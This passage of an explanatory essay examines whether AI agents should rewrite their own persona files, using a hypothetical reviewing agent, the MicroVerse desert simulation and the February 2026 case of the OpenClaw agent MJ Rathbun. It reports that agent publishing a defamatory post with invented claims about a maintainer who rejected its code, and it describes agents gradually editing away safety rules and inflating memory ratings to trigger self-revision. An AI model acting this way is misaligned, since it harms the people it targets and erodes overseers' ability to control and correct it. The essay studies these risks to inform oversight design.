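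The changes in trait scores hardly carried over to the agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues gave the agents ten scenarios with concrete choices, and the correlation between changes in trait scores and changes in choices ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. Alisch and colleagues found a much stronger effect, but their agents had accumulated hours of their own notes, while Wang's agents had a single event and a reflection on it.

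Neither study tested anything like Mara's rule. Her laboratory could test it with two copies of her that have the same persona and a dozen invented memories each. In both sets of memories, she objects to weak trials in the same words, but Jonas thanks her in one set and complains that she is slowing him down in the other. If the second copy then lets more small trials pass than the first, her experiences have changed her character even though nobody has edited her persona.

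## Should an agent be able to rewrite its own character?

Mara's experiences can change how she behaves while her persona stays the same. If she also has permission to edit the persona, she can turn one experience into an instruction that the harness loads in every later session.

Her developers decide who may make such an edit, and they have four main options:

- Only people can edit the persona. The agent can read it but can't change it, as with Letta's read-only blocks.
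- The agent proposes an edit, and a person approves or rejects it.
- The agent edits the persona freely, and the software saves every version.
- The harness keeps a fixed original beside a current version that the agent can edit, and shows the model both.

OpenClaw's default is closest to free editing. Its *SOUL.md template* ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The template also includes a request to tell the user about any change, but the edit takes effect even if the agent doesn't. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a group of these agents at Northeastern University that can read, edit and extend all their own files.

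Hermes Agent leans towards human control. Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* directs users to edit the persona file themselves, and the software never replaces an existing file with its default. For a temporary change, users can choose a ready-made personality, such as "teacher", without altering the file. But leaving the editing to users is only a convention, which protects the file less than a lock would.

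### Mara's edit under four rules

Jonas asked Mara for bluntness on 3 March. Suppose she concludes that bluntness should be part of her character and drafts this change to SOUL.md:

```
Before
Be plain and brief.
Say so when evidence is weak, even if nobody has asked.

After
Be blunt and brief. Commit to a clear verdict on every draft.
```

The new version wrongly applies to everyone in the laboratory, although only Jonas asked for bluntness. It also drops the rule about weak evidence, and bluntness about a draft's style can't replace that rule.

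| Who can edit | What happens to the draft | What the model receives in September |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | Mara can't save it, so she records Jonas's wish in USER.md | The old persona and Jonas's preference |
| Mara proposes, a person approves | The laboratory accepts it, rejects it or keeps part of it | Whatever the reviewer let through |
| Mara edits freely, with a saved history | It takes effect at the next session | The new persona, without the rule |
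| A fixed original beside a current version | It changes only the current version | Both versions, so the rule is there but may look outdated |

Human control works best here because the request concerned one user and there is already a file for his preferences. It would work less well if the whole laboratory wanted a blunter assistant and nobody edited the persona.

Approval is only as good as the reviewer. If Mara describes her edit as "a blunter tone" and Jonas approves it without reading the deleted line, the result is the same as with free editing. Jonas may also be the wrong person to ask, since his colleagues would have to live with the change. Careful reviewers miss things too. If a reviewer catches nine harmful edits in ten, and each catch is independent, the chance of catching all of twenty is

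0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

With free editing, the laboratory can restore the rule from the saved history once somebody notices it is missing. That may take a while, because people rarely notice when an agent doesn't object. Restoring the file also doesn't undo the advice Mara gave in the meantime.

If the prompt contains both versions, the model has to reconcile them. If the harness presents the current version as who Mara is now, she may treat the rule about weak evidence as something she has outgrown. Her developers could prevent this by stating which lines of the original remain binding. She could then adjust her tone but would still be bound by the rule.

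### Reasons to let a persona change

An agent's makers write its persona before it has done any work, so some of the persona will be wrong. Bau Lab describes a newly deployed agent as generic and expects it to adapt to its surroundings. Mira, one of the lab's agents, sent unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop. A line about unsolicited email would be a sensible addition to Mira's persona, and its makers might not have thought to include one.

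An agent that can edit its own character can also change very little. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a researcher describes an OpenClaw agent that updated its own files. Its SOUL.md was still mostly the default text, with a short section on what it had learned. When the researcher asked why it hadn't changed more, the agent answered that it didn't yet have enough experience to rewrite the foundations. This is one user's early impression, and the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it changed so little.

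Some personas are bad from the start. If a bad persona is locked and the only person who can correct it has stopped paying attention, the agent will keep following it. An agent's role can also change. If the laboratory moved Mara from reviewing drafts to answering questions from patients' families, a persona that suited Jonas could do harm.

Many lessons, however, don't need a change of persona. When the Hugging Face researcher's agent kept going in circles while debugging, the researcher suggested that it take notes on what it had tried. The agent saved the suggestion as a memory and mostly followed it afterwards. Jonas's request for bluntness also belongs in memory, with what Mara knows about him. The case for self-editing is stronger when a lesson should apply to every user and task and no person is available to make the change.

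### Reasons to keep it fixed

An agent judges each edit with the persona it has at the time. If Mara makes herself a little more agreeable, a more agreeable Mara considers the next edit. Her rule about weak evidence might go through these versions:

```
1. Say so when evidence is weak, even if nobody has asked.
2. Say so when evidence is very weak, even if nobody has asked.
3. Say so when evidence is very weak and affects the conclusion.
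4. Mention very weak evidence if Jonas asks about it.
```

Each change has a plausible reason, and a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might approve them all. Comparing version 4 with version 1 shows that Mara no longer has to speak up unasked. A fixed original is useful for this comparison even if the model never sees it.

A rule is also easier to lose than to recover. Suppose Mara reconsiders her persona every week and has a 2% chance each time of dropping the rule. The chance that it survives a year is

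0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35

Once the rule has gone, nothing in the persona reminds her to put it back.

Agents are also bad at judging which edits they need, because they predict their own behaviour badly, as Blandfort and Pawar found. Mara might soften her persona because she believes she is too harsh, when she actually lets most weak trials pass. If an agent is free to edit its persona, text from outsiders, such as web pages and other agents' messages, can also end up in it.

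Self-editing also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an agent's conduct. When people write every line of a persona, the laboratory can ask who added a harmful line and why, but if the agent can add lines too, a person may deny responsibility for a harmful one.

### Twenty-five agents in a desert

*MicroVerse*, from August 2026, gives agents a fixed original profile and an editable current one. Its 25 agents run on Claude Haiku 4.5 and live in a simulated desert of 50 by 50 cells. They lose water every turn and die when they run out. A central source produces about 37 units a turn, which isn't enough for all 25 when each uses 2.

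Each profile lists an agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The personas range from deeply helpful to ruthless. One persona, a former water engineer named Kael, will not poison or sabotage a well. Another, Mire, starts with no moral boundaries.

Agents see both profiles on every turn but can change the current one only during reflection. As in Smallville, reflection begins when the importance ratings of new memories add up to a set threshold. Witnessing a death is rated 9 out of 10, so five such memories reach a threshold of 40 and seventeen reach a threshold of 150. The model then reads both profiles with its most important memories and decides whether to revise. It is instructed to revise only if the experiences have really changed it, and is told that most reflections change nothing.

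The researchers ran the simulation for 40 turns at each of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average turn of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

The pattern follows almost automatically from the design. To reach 150 within 40 turns, an agent has to record memories worth an average of

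150 / 40 = 3.75 points per turn

so few agents got the chance to reflect. The numbers alone would be weak evidence. If the six revisions at thresholds 40 and 150 had fallen on those 50 agents at random, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 19% of the time.

A developer who sets the reflection threshold therefore influences how often an agent's character can change. The agent also has some influence, because it will reach the threshold sooner if it rates its memories highly.

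### The boundaries they added

An earlier pilot had nine runs of up to 300 turns, three at each of three levels of water use, with a threshold of 60. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the most common theme was self-deception, with 27 (24%). Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Drusa, who leads a cult, resolved not to disguise a desire for power in spiritual language.

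Hale, a water trader who profits from scarcity, produced the longest series of revisions. In one run he completed no trades, changed his identity five times, and came to describe himself as "capable of self-deception". He also invented the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. In six of his nine runs he died before he could reflect, so the revisions in the study come only from agents that survived long enough to make them.

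The prompts may have encouraged the remarks about self-deception, although they never mention it. At each reflection, the model compares a past self with a present one and considers whether it has changed. The system prompt also ends with an invitation to "become whoever you become". Hiding the original profile during reflection would test whether the comparison matters, but the researchers haven't done this yet. They also chose the self-deception theme after reading the results, without independent raters.

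Some of the revisions look like improvements to bad personas. In the threshold runs, the ruthless agents gained a net two boundaries that protect others at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and none at 150. They may have learned these boundaries from their experience in the desert, or the boundaries may reflect Haiku's default character. *MicroVerse* has no run without personas, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

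Counting boundaries can also mislead. In one pilot run, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries, but only one of them protected other agents. The researchers' software compares the wording of two lines to decide whether they are versions of the same boundary. One of its two tests divides the number of words the lines share by the number of different words across both, and the result must be at least 0.8.

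If Mara inserts "very" before "weak" in her rule, the two versions share 11 of 12 words:

11 / 12 ≈ 0.92

The software would record one modified boundary. If she changes the rule to "Say so when evidence is weak, if Jonas has asked", they share 9 of 12:

9 / 12 = 0.75

This counts as one boundary removed and another added. The total stays the same in both cases, even though the second change ends her duty to speak up without being asked.

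The study measures only what agents write about themselves, which is its main limitation. The simulation logs every action and doesn't enforce the boundaries, so researchers could check whether a revision predicts later behavior, but the paper reports no such check. The threshold runs produced only eight revisions, with one run per threshold and a single model, so the results are best taken as a demonstration of how to record changes in stated identity.

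### An agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with an editable persona, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He had closed the agent's request to make a small change to the library because the project requires a human who understands any new code.

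Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's description of how the agent researched his past contributions and personal information, presented invented details as true, and accused him of prejudice and fear of competition. The agent later published an apology.

It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. Willison (2026) thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that an operator could easily have prompted it. The operator came forward anonymously later that month. Shambaugh's series on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces much of the operator's statement.

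The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it often. The operator switched it between models from several companies and usually sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it was published. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh, beginning with "if".

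Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Part of his evidence, reported on The Shamblog, is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence that an agent was running, but the operator could still have messaged it during that time.

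### Who wrote which lines of the SOUL.md?

The operator published the agent's persona file, and the agent posted a matching copy without the last few lines. Neither copy shows who wrote each line or when, but comparing the file with OpenClaw's texts narrows the possibilities. *SOUL.md* (2026), a copy of the default persona that a user saved less than three weeks after the attack, shows roughly what the agent would have started with.

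| Text in MJ Rathbun's file | Closest text from OpenClaw | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant with no personality is "a search engine with extra steps" | Almost the same in the default | The default |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The default has "You're becoming someone" in the same place | A person, judging by the spelling |
| Rules on brevity, swearing and stock openings | Almost the same in OpenClaw's personality guide | Perhaps the guide |
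| "Don't stand down" | None | Unknown |
| "Champion Free Speech", followed by a misspelt reference to the First Amendment | None | Perhaps a person, judging by the spelling |
| "Everything else is fair game" | None | Unknown |

The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and could have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh considers both the possibility that the operator wrote the file much as published and the possibility that the agent gradually edited it into that form. He thinks the truth is probably in between, and that the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added some.

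He counts the lines that sound like AI writing as evidence of self-editing. The similarity to OpenClaw's guide weakens that evidence, because the guide includes a prompt that users can paste into a chat to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md with strong opinions and no corporate language. If that prompt was already available, the operator could have chosen every change while the agent did all the writing.

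That prompt would be a poor choice for Mara. It tells the agent to stop hedging with "it depends" and commit to a view, but when Jonas asks what forty patients can prove, the right answer may start with "it depends".

### Did the file cause the attack?

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions could write such a post. He is also struck by how ordinary the file is, since nothing in it resembles the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. Some of the instructions discourage such a post, including those not to be an "asshole" and to prefer charm to cruelty.

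The persona is one of several possible causes of the attack. The operator had told the agent to blog often and left it to handle complaints by itself. The underlying model might have responded aggressively with any persona, or the operator might have ordered the attack. OpenClaw's current template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, which MJ Rathbun's file lacks. But even with that instruction, the agent might have treated the post as part of the blogging it had been told to do.

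Researchers could test the file's influence the same way they would test a memory entry's. They could give copies of an agent the same rejected request and the same freedom to blog, some with MJ Rathbun's persona and some with the default, then remove the combative lines one at a time. They would have to repeat the test with several models because the operator used several. Even a clear result couldn't prove what happened in February.

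The uncertainty about who wrote the combative lines in the file also affects how people assign blame. In a GitHub comment, the agent argued that it could act only within the parameters it had been given and that the operator's guidance had come too late. The operator claimed not to know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh. But if the agent wrote those lines, it could do so only because the operator had let it edit the file and had stopped watching. The uncertainty therefore doesn't clear the operator, though it makes it harder to tell whether they chose a combative persona or failed to notice one developing.

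Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked to see the history of the SOUL.md. A record of old versions would show when each line appeared. The record would also have to include who asked for each edit to settle who was responsible for the line, since an agent can write a line at a person's request.
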